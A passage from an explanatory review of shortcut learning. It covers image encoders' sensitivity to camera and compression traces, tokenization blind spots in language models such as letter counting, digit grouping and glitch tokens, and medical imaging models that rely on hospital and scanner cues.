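The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set, using CLIP's method. The network trained on the strongest correlation was the worst at recognising objects, and file settings and camera type interfered most with its recognition. The network trained on the weakest correlation recognised objects best and tended to show the least interference. Two other network designs gave similar results. The pattern was less clear for how easily a linear classifier could identify the settings, so an encoding can contain a trace that has little effect on recognition.

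The three sets contain different pictures, so other explanations are possible. The researchers report that the same topics were common in all three sets, but the sets may differ in unmeasured ways. Each set is also tiny compared with the roughly two billion pictures used to train some encoders.

Correlations probably do not explain everything. SigLIP learns from captions, as CLIP does, but Ramos and colleagues found that it retains less information about JPEG settings. They could not investigate the cause in CLIP itself because its training data are private.

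Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. A linear classifier could still identify a picture's JPEG settings from these networks' encodings with 29.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. The researchers suspect that Stable Diffusion reproduces traces from its own training photos, including how those traces correlate with what the photos show. But a network trained on only one JPEG setting may also never have learned to treat pictures with different settings alike.

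### Two remedies

Both remedies in the study make an encoder depend less on these traces. One randomly changes the colours of the training pictures, blurs them and turns some grey. Blur erases much of the fine pattern that compression and resizing leave, but on its own it did little against camera traces. The three changes together reduced sensitivity to both kinds of trace. DINOv2 trains on pictures altered in this way, which may be why it is one of the least sensitive encoders.

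The other remedy works on an encoder that has already been trained. The researchers add a layer that converts each encoding into another of the same length, and train it against a classifier in two alternating steps:

1. The classifier learns to identify a picture's JPEG setting from the converted encoding.
2. The layer learns to make the classifier's answers as uncertain as possible. It also learns to push apart the encodings of pictures with the same JPEG setting, while staying close to the original encodings.

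After ten rounds, the layer hides much of the JPEG information that the classifier could use. The table gives results for both remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last three rows are gaps in percentage points. For JPEG settings and resizing, the gap is between the test where the settings agree with the right answer and the test where they conflict with it. For camera type, the gap is between the test where the wrong options come from the other kind of camera and the test where they come from the same kind as the photo being matched.

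| | No remedy | Altered pictures | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects recognised | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| JPEG setting identified (guessing 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing identified (guessing 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera make identified (guessing 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Gap due to JPEG settings | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
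| Gap due to resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Gap due to camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The added layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also made resizing and camera make harder to identify. This fits the results from the planted correlations, where a link with JPEG settings also made networks more sensitive to other traces. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on fine pixel patterns in general. They contrast this with earlier work on other biases, in which reducing one bias made others worse.

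Each remedy lowered this network's recognition accuracy by about one percentage point. On the released encoders, the added layer left recognition unchanged or slightly better. Neither remedy removed the traces entirely, and a more flexible classifier might recover more of them than a linear one can.

Reducing the traces also helped with unfamiliar pictures. Training the ResNet-50 on altered pictures raised its accuracy from 34.5 to 37.7 per cent on ImageNet-R, a set of artworks and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent on sketches. The added layer helped the most sensitive encoders most but sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

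Minderer and colleagues had used a similar contest in 2020, but they altered the pictures instead of the encodings. A small network learned to make slight changes that would make the training task as hard as possible, which led it to remove shortcuts. The main network had to work out which way up a picture was, and the researchers added artificial colour fringes that revealed the answer. A classifier trained on the main network's encodings then recognised only 19.3 per cent of objects, compared with 81.8 per cent without the fringes. When the small network altered the fringed pictures during training, the classifier recognised 73.5 per cent.

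They also pointed out that any shortcut could be what a later task needs, so they trained on both altered and unaltered pictures and combined the two kinds of encoding.

### Using the traces to spot generated pictures

Stojnić and colleagues tested three of their networks as detectors of AI-generated pictures, labelling each picture as real or generated according to the most similar known example. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet averaged 57.3 per cent across 19 test sets, where guessing would give 50. Networks trained with strong planted JPEG correlations did better. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to fine pixel patterns partly explains why encoders such as CLIP make good detectors.

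Other explanations may matter more for newer encoders. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trained linear classifiers on pictures from a single generator and tested them on pictures from social media and internet forums. DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder, reached 94.0 per cent, while its predecessor DINOv2 reached 63.6 per cent. They attribute the improvement mainly to the growing number of generated pictures in the web data used to train newer encoders. They did not train encoders with and without such pictures, so other differences between the two versions could also explain the improvement.

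Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, made generated copies of real photos by adding noise in small steps and having an image generator remove it. The more noise they added, the more likely the detector was to classify the copy as generated, even when the copy still showed the same scene. The differences that mattered were mostly in the low and middle frequencies, which JPEG compression damages less, and a DINOv3 detector remained fairly accurate on pictures compressed at quality 55. A detector that relied mainly on fine traces would probably have done much worse.

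Camera and compression traces may therefore matter more to detectors built on CLIP than to those built on DINOv3. If so, adding the trace-hiding layer to CLIP could make it better at recognizing objects but worse as a detector. Stojnić and colleagues did not report testing this.

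## Does splitting text into tokens create blind spots in language models?

Cameras and compression discard part of a scene, but a tokenizer normally keeps every character of a typed sentence. The data processing inequality therefore puts no extra limit on what a model could infer from the tokens. Yet large language models used to count two r's in "strawberry", and many people blamed the tokenizer.

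### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a file compression method. BPE builds its list of tokens, the vocabulary, by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a collection of text. Suppose the collection consists of "raw" three times, "straw" and "berry" twice each, and "saw" and "dry" once each. At first, every letter is a separate token.

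1. The most common pair is "a" and "w", which occurs six times, so "aw" becomes a token.
2. The most common pair is now "r" and "aw", with five occurrences, so "raw" becomes a token.
3. After that, "r" and "y" lead with three occurrences, so "ry" becomes a token.

The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. It splits "strawberry", which never occurs in the collection, into s|t|raw|b|e|r|ry. The model receives seven numbers, one for each token, and the number for "ry" does not indicate that the token contains an r.

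Real tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and keep merging them until they have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into str|aw|berry, but a capital letter, a space or a bracket in front can change the split. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 such variants of "strawberry" that together use 22 different tokens. A model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

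Tokenizers also split numbers. A plain BPE tokenizer may have a token for 710 but none for 711 because 710 was more common in its training text. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123|456|7. People who write 1,234,567 group the digits from the right, as 1|234|567.

### The case that tokenization loses nothing

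Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that letter counts add up over tokens. If a text consists of the tokens z₁ to zₙ, the number of times the letter a occurs in it is

#ₐ(text) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

A model doesn't need to receive letters one by one to count them. The vocabulary is finite, so a table could list how many times each letter appears in each token, and the model could look up the entries and add them. For the r's in s|t|raw|b|e|r|ry, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3.

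On this view, a model that miscounts letters either hasn't learned how its tokens are spelled or hasn't used that knowledge. The tokenizer may still contribute to the error, because the model has to infer the spelling of "berry" from indirect evidence, such as places in its training text where someone spells a word out.

Boman's paper contains no experiments, but it does say what a good one would look like. The researcher changes one stage of the process, such as the way the text is cut, and measures the change in the error rate:

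Δ = (error rate before the change) − (error rate after it)

If Δ is positive, the change helped. That stage may not be the only cause of the errors, though, because changing it also changes the input to every later stage.

### Looking for the count inside the model

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, searched for letter counts inside 12 small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They gave the models 10,000 unfinished sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is" and took the most likely next token as the answer, which left no room for reasoning. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33 per cent, and most models scored close to that. The basic Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the basic Llama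 models spread their answers almost evenly.

Datta and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activations, as others had done to find camera traces in image encodings. At the last token of the word, the classifiers identified the correct count more than 80 per cent of the time in most layers, on words not in their training data. In the Qwen model the researchers examined most closely, the classifiers were less accurate at the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. The researchers also tracked the probabilities of the possible answers from layer to layer. The last layers pushed the model towards its default answer, by about 30 per cent in the small Qwen model and 7 per cent in the small Llama one.

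The models seem to encode the count but not use it, like the video models that missed events their frames clearly showed. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only about 100 questions that the model got wrong, where a wrong answer has to be ahead by the final layer, so some of the late shift toward wrong answers comes from the choice of questions. The classifiers may also have relied partly on word length, since words with three p's tend to be longer than words with one. Datta and colleagues did not try to repair the models, which would have been the most direct test.

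### Random strings against English words

If long tokens hide letters, strings split into shorter tokens should be easier for models. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included counting the characters in a string, recognising palindromes and finding the longest of several strings. Each task used both English words and random strings of matching length. The words averaged 3.2 characters per token and the random strings 1.9.

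After a strict correction for the number of tests, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. If familiarity determined difficulty, the English words should have been easier. The other 172 comparisons showed no clear difference, so the effect is real but far from universal.

The most detailed evidence comes from character counting. Without a reasoning step, the models correctly counted the characters in 97.7 per cent of English words that were a single token, but in only 46.2 per cent of words with six or more tokens. Gemma 4, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and is split into unde|cl|ared. These results are consistent with models knowing the lengths of common tokens but adding them up badly. However, words with many tokens are also longer and rarer, and either difference could make their characters harder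 to count.

Larni and colleagues also report that random strings scored higher than English words with the same number of tokens. This is weaker evidence, because the random strings have only 1.9 characters per token, so they are shorter and easier to count.

Bigger models counted more accurately. With four worked examples, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters counted 69.8, 88.0 and 95.8 per cent of strings correctly. Size did not help with a harder task, in which the models had to copy the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 6.75 per cent of the time. A per-token table of lengths would in principle be enough here too, but the model would have to add up hundreds of entries without error.

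### Adding long numbers

The clearest evidence that the cut itself matters comes from arithmetic. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits. They could send the models only text and not tokens, so they put commas in the numbers to force the tokenizer to group digits from the right. One of their sums was

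8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536

When 8,302,080 + 3,529,456 = 11,831,536 is written with commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the groups in the same position (080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11). Without commas, the numbers are split into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer into 118|315|36. Adding the first tokens, 830 + 352, gives 1,182. The first three digits form the first token of the answer, but the 2 belongs to the next token, where a carry turns it into a 3.

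GPT-4 answered 84.4 per cent of 90 problems correctly without commas and 98.9 per cent with them, reducing its mistakes from 14 to 1. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent. In a larger test of GPT-3.5 without commas, accuracy was only 8.25 per cent when the answer had more digits than either number. Almost every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth, which begins the second token, wrong.

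Commas change the text as well as the tokens, so Singh and Strouse ran controls. Grouping digits from the right with spaces, dots, dollar signs or hash signs worked about as well as with commas, so the benefit did not depend on a familiar way of writing numbers. Separators that grouped digits from the left did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from having more tokens.

These scores are now out of date. The gap was already smaller in larger models, and some models, including PaLM and Llama 2, already used tokenizers that give every digit its own token. When worked examples showed GPT-3.5 how to regroup the digits from right to left before adding, it did nearly as well as when it received the numbers in that form. Current models can write out their working in the same way or use a calculator.

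### Replacing a word with itself

Different token sequences can spell the same text. The vocabulary usually contains "February" both with and without a leading space, and a tokenizer that has "unbelievable" as one token may also have "un", "bel" and "ievable". In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) suspected that this misleads models. They put brackets around 5 per cent of the main words in news articles and asked open models (the paper counts ten but lists eleven) to replace each marked word and change nothing else.

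In more than 11,000 replacement attempts, the models sometimes returned the same word in different tokens. Ayoobi and colleagues call these phantom edits and sort them into eight types, such as splitting "HIV" into H|IV. They conclude that the models act as if they had replaced the word because the token IDs changed. In Gemma3-4B, the model they studied most closely, about 72 per cent of phantom edits swapped a single token for another, mostly the same word with or without its leading space.

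The brackets may explain many of these failures more simply. A word straight after a bracket has no space before it, while the same word in running text does. A model that copies the word without the bracket, instead of replacing it, will therefore produce a different token. On this reading, the model is only copying, and the token changes as a side effect.

The researchers' follow-up experiment has the same weakness. They blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, which cut such edits to between 0 and 5 per cent of attempts and led most models to leave fewer words unchanged. But blocking those tokens also removes one way of copying the word, so it would push a model towards a real replacement whatever caused the phantom edits. Splits inside a word, such as un|bel|ievable, are harder to dismiss because no bracket forces them.

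### Glitch tokens

Some tokens are blind spots. The string " SolidGoldMagikarp", with its leading space, is one token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and other models that used this vocabulary could not reliably repeat it. Researchers call such entries glitch tokens or, more precisely, under-trained tokens. They arise because developers build the tokenizer and train the model separately, often on different text, so a string that is common in the tokenizer's text may hardly occur in the model's training text.

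BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. In the small example above, "aw" remains a separate token only in the word "saw". If the model's training text never contained "saw", that token would never appear in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found many real cases, such as " TheNitrome", a leftover piece of " TheNitromeFan" in GPT-2's vocabulary. In StarCoder2, a model for programming, they traced several under-trained tokens to a single document full of run-together Latin filler text.

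Their method of finding such tokens relies on the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model. Training adjusts a token's input embedding when that token occurs in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the embeddings a little at each step. If a token never occurs, its embedding only shrinks, so it ends up close to zero.

Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and there this test does not work. For those, Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens they know to be unused, which gives a reference u, and measure how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

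distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

A small distance means the token resembles the unused ones. They then take the most suspicious 2 per cent of the vocabulary and ask the model to repeat each token in several prompts that make repetition easy. If the model gives the token a probability below 1 per cent in every prompt, they count it as confirmed.

They checked the shortcut on OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data. The embedding scores closely followed how often each token occurred in that data. Testing all 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and testing only the 993 most suspicious found 175 of those 191. Across the models they examined, typically 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed cases, while Llama 3 8B, whose tokenizer extends one built for other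 models, had 556.

Weight decay also makes these tokens different from ordinary hard-to-read text. If two tokens both have embeddings close to zero, the model receives almost the same input for either one, even though the tokenizer distinguishes them.

The embedding test requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders test private models by asking them to repeat suspicious strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of these strings. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer and new glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Strings that confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models. The survey dates from 2024 and does not cover later models.

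A later experiment suggests that developers can reduce the problem. In *MUTANT*, Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about 1 billion parameters with vocabularies that were 90 per cent identical. The remaining 10 per cent consisted of more word fragments in one model and common phrases such as "in the morning" in the other. The model with the phrases had far fewer under-trained tokens.

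### How models cope with unusual cuts

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) broke every word in a set of school maths problems into single letters. If models depended entirely on their usual tokens, this should make them fail. The table gives the percentage of problems they solved.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
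|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |

The largest Qwen model lost less than three points, while the smallest lost more than half its score. The models did not comment on the odd input or rewrite it before solving the problem.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can handle text split into characters because they reconstruct the original words internally. The researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters and compared the models' activations with the embeddings of whole words. At the best layer, 51 to 97 per cent of tokens were recoverable, depending on the model and the set of questions.

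The models also relied on these recovered words. Subtracting a word's direction from the internal numbers at that word's letters sharply reduced accuracy when the subtraction began in the early layers. Starting in later layers did little harm, presumably because the models had already used the words by then. Preventing a word's letters from exchanging information in the first layers reduced both the recovery of words and accuracy.

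But the recovery score does not fully explain how many points each model lost. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 2 and 9 points on the four sets of questions. Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36, even though it recovered a larger share of the words than Qwen. Most of Llama's recovery came in later layers, which may have been too late to help.

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) changed how a prompt was split into tokens without changing its text, for example by giving a model prob|able instead of probable. Training normally uses only the standard split, so there is no obvious reason for a model to treat the two versions alike. The researchers compared OLMo-2 7B's activations at the end of a prompt under both splits, at different points in its training. The average difference never reached zero, but it shrank as training went on in every layer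 they examined except the last, where it grew.

The model has learned that the standard and unusual ways of splitting a text into tokens mean roughly the same thing, but it still computes something slightly different for each, and this affects its answers. On a set of programming tasks, the finished model failed more often with unusual splits than with the standard one. It also solved a few tasks with unusual splits that it did not solve in many sampled answers to the standard prompt.

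Unusual token splits do much more damage when someone also adds characters. Zhuo and colleagues designed a method to discourage cheating in online exams that inserts invisible characters after every visible one. Students see a normal question, but when they paste it into a chatbot, the hidden characters are included. With one hidden character per visible one, Qwen3-30B's score on the maths problems fell from 95.6 to 57.5 per cent, and with three it fell to 2.2 per cent. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6 per cent with three.

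In a variant, the researchers inserted the letter A instead, and one A after each character did more harm than two. The tokenizer had merged many of the A's with their neighbours. When the researchers forced one token per character on the same text, the anomaly disappeared. This changed how the text was split without changing the information in it, so it is the kind of test that Boman asks for.

Splitting words into more tokens also makes text slower and more expensive to process. BPE builds tokens from character sequences that are common in its training text, so words in less common languages break into many pieces. Rana and colleagues found that the Llama 4 tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word for English and 10.5 for Oriya, a language of eastern India. With a tokenizer designed for Indian languages, their small model produced text 44 per cent faster than with Llama's, but its average score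 on Indian-language tests was only slightly higher, at 39.4 per cent against 38.8. Models this small score near chance on some of those tests, so a difference would be hard to detect.

### Spelling-aware embeddings and byte-level models

Rabe and colleagues tried to give models the spelling directly. Their embedding for a token t is the average of the ordinary one and one built from the token's letters:

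e(t) = ½ (e_token(t) + e_letters(t))

The second part sums the embeddings of the token's first 16 bytes, each marked with its position. In a model of about 800 million parameters, this raised accuracy at counting how often a given letter appears in a word from 12.6 to 27.4 per cent, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3 to 16.2 per cent. Neither version of the model could spell a word backwards.

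The new embeddings also improved general language prediction as much as about 8 per cent more computing would have. Spelling may not be the main reason, because the model kept about three-quarters of the improvement when the researchers gave each token the spelling of a random other token. They did not report how well that version counted letters, so the gain in letter counting could still come from real spelling.

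A more radical remedy is to drop the tokenizer and feed the model bytes. Such models can match token-based ones trained on the same data, but they need much more computation because the same text becomes a far longer sequence. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta's researchers introduced in 2024, reduces the computation by grouping bytes. A small network predicts each next byte, and a new group begins wherever that prediction is uncertain, often at the start of a word. The large network then processes only the groups, while smaller networks convert between groups and bytes. H-Net, from 2025, learns where to place the boundaries as the rest of the model trains. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues thought such designs might eventually replace tokenizers but considered them riskier for large training runs because they are complex.

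### Reasoning, code and the strongest models

Reasoning can help without a change of architecture. Every token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a model that first spells out "strawberry" letter by letter has single letters to count. When Qwen3.6-27B was tested on recognising palindromes, reasoning raised its accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 per cent without examples, but lowered it from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent with four worked examples. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary code for tasks that need exact positions in a long text. A single line of Python can count the r's in any word.

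The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies, and SyntaxBench left out models with private weights. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini made mistakes on variants of the strawberry question, such as misspellings with an extra r, although leading models by then answered the original question correctly. They picked these examples by hand after a few attempts, so the failure rate is unknown. They also suspect that developers had trained some models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters, and a better test would use made-up words and compare results with and without code.

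## What do medical models learn from the scanner instead of the patient?

Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to stand and fixed machines in the radiology department for patients who can walk. If the two machines leave different traces in their images, as different cameras do, a model can learn something about how ill a patient is from those traces without examining the lungs. Training rewards this, and correct guesses made this way also raise the model's score when it is tested on X-rays from the same hospital.

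### Pneumonia, hip fractures and COVID-19

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new X-rays from the training sites and from the other sites.

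Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2 per cent) than in those from NIH (1.2 per cent). Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. About 92 per cent of all the pneumonia cases in the combined data would get the higher score, but only about 20 per cent of the other X-rays. The AUC of a rule with only two scores is

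AUC = ½ + (share of cases with the higher score − share of non-cases with it)/2 = ½ + (0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ranked chest X-rays only by how common pneumonia was at the hospital they came from, and it detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily have learned this rule, because networks trained to recognise the hospital got more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays right.

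The pneumonia network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals explained the gap, the researchers resampled the training data. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

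Indiana supplied only about 40 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are uncertain (the 95 per cent interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885). Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, but worse at each other's. Zech and colleagues also could not determine how the hospitals differed beyond their pneumonia rates and equipment.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays from a single health system. The networks predicted 20 things: whether the hip was fractured, five patient traits and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures. They identified the scanner model perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) and the scanner brand almost perfectly (0.98). They were much less accurate at predicting whether a doctor had marked the X-ray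 as a priority (0.79) or whether the hip was fractured (0.78).

The researchers then tested the fracture network on X-rays from patients with and without fractures who were matched on traits such as age, and the AUC fell to 0.67. When the groups were also matched on hospital procedures, including which scanner was used, it fell to 0.52, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.58 that includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. On this evidence, the network had learned very little about what a broken hip looks like. The result shows only that this network had easier cues available, not that a network can't learn to recognize a fracture.

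Early COVID-19 detectors could take an obvious shortcut by recognizing which collection an X-ray came from. Few hospitals had published X-rays of infected patients in early 2020, so developers often took positive cases from one public collection and negative cases from an older one. Any difference between the collections could then help a model separate infected from uninfected patients. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. Their networks were almost perfect on new X-rays from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The parts of the images that influenced the networks' predictions included text and position markers near the edges, which carry no information about the lungs.

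DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model at a new hospital is not enough, because the same shortcut may work there. If the new hospital also uses its portable machines mainly for the sickest patients, a network that recognises portable X-rays will pass the test.

Not every collection has this problem. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four sets of COVID-19 X-rays with networks trained to respond to one cue each, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network could use its cue to separate positive from negative X-rays, the set contained that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public set made by computer scientists, contained both sharpness and contrast shortcuts. The other three sets, put together by medical professionals, contained neither.

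### The dispute over race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, including at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

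To find the cue, the researchers then trained simple models on facts that a network might be extracting from the image and compared the scores.

| What the model received | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| The patient's diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
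| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

None of these facts could explain the networks' performance. The AUC for identifying Black patients stayed at 0.945 or higher when the researchers removed the brightest parts of the X-rays, which show bone. Networks still did well when the researchers filtered out all the coarse structure, leaving no recognisable anatomy. They usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, and slightly better than chance even with pictures of 4 by 4 pixels.

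To test whether networks were using differences in equipment to predict race, Gichoya and colleagues also trained them on X-rays from a single type of equipment and from a single hospital location. The networks still performed well. The researchers also noted that in two of the datasets, MIMIC and CheXpert, hospitals had imaged all patients in the same locations and with the same processes, presumably regardless of race. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues had found a much lower AUC of 0.66 in 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect the difference arose because that study reused a network trained on other X-rays, but they could not check because they had no access to the data.

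Their conclusion that equipment did not matter has a weak point, because images from a single machine can still differ in ways that a network trained on them can use. The patient may face towards or away from the detector, the technician may include more or less of the body, and the software may choose a different brightness window.

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Lotter used the same two public datasets to test the imaging processes that Gichoya and colleagues had presumed to be independent of race. He changed the brightness window and the field of view of existing X-rays, which shifted the scores of networks trained to predict race. The settings also differed between racial groups in the original data, for example in how often hospitals had used each type of view, so these processes were not entirely independent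 of race.

Networks that read chest X-rays make different mistakes for different groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public datasets totalling 707,626 images. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom a network labels as having no finding. In one of the datasets, MIMIC, the rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was also higher for Hispanic women than for white women.

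The groups with more underdiagnosis also had fewer false alarms. Poorer images or less training data would tend to increase both kinds of error, whereas a shift in a group's scores relative to the threshold raises one and lowers the other.

Lotter set a separate threshold for each type of X-ray view instead of using one for all X-rays. This reduced the racial gap in underdiagnosis without using the patient's race, so part of the gap came from how hospitals had taken the pictures.

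Neither study establishes where the rest of the racial signal comes from. Lotter showed that acquisition settings influence the networks but did not claim that they explain the whole signal, and some of it could come from a real physical difference that nobody has identified. Underdiagnosis could also come from the diagnoses in these datasets. Software extracted them from doctors' reports, so if doctors missed more disease in some groups, the networks would learn to miss it too.

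### How a laboratory marks a tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining tissue under a microscope, and every stage of preparing it affects how it looks. A laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. The colours depend on the thickness of the slice, the staining recipe and the batch of dye.

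A slide scanner then photographs the slice at high magnification. Scanners differ in their optics, which affect sharpness, their light sources, which affect contrast, and their manufacturers' software, which may compress the image (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025, *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*). The image is too large for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into small tiles, and a small model combines the tiles' encodings into one prediction for the slide.

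Many researchers train such models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public American archive. Each sample's source-site code identifies both an institution and a cancer study, so a model that recognises where a slide came from can often infer the type of cancer. If a researcher splits the slides at random into training and test sets, slides from each source end up in both, and a model that uses this shortcut scores highly.

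More data from the same few institutions does not solve this. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that even large collections can come from few institutions, so a model trained on them may have seen only a narrow range of patients, stains and scanners.

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found that a classifier could predict a slide's medical centre from the encodings of pathology models more accurately than it could predict the cancer type or the organ. When the models got the cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse a tile with tiles of a different cancer from the same centre.

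To measure the effect, they introduced a robustness index based on each tile's nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar encodings. The index leaves out neighbours that share both the tile's tissue class and its hospital, since either could explain the similarity. It divides the number that share only the class by the number that share only the hospital. If five of a tile's ten neighbours share both, three share only the class and two share only the hospital, the ratio is 3/2. A value above 1 means that biology affects the similarity more than the hospital does. Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 had an index above 1.

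PathoROB, a later benchmark by an overlapping team, applies the idea on a larger scale. It expresses the index as a share, A/(A + B), which is 0.6 for the same tile and has a maximum of 1. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, the benchmark contains about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres and covers 28 biological classes. PathoROB balances the classes across hospitals. From TCGA, for example, it uses 94 combinations of two classes and two centres in which both centres supplied both classes, so a model could not infer the class from the centre.

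In a test of 20 encoders, a simple classifier could identify an image tile's hospital from their encodings with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the encoders scored from 0.463 to 0.877 on a robustness index, so none was fully robust. For tiles from one set of lymph nodes, Phikon-v2's encodings grouped mainly by hospital, while Virchow2's grouped mainly by whether the tissue was normal or tumour, and only then by hospital.

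In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. This is the same error the pneumonia network made, except that this model relied on traces of the stain and scanner rather than the X-ray machine.

PathoROB cannot isolate the scanner's contribution to that fingerprint, because hospitals may differ in equipment, staining, surgical technique and patients. Measuring that contribution requires scanning the same slide on several machines.

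### The same slide on five scanners

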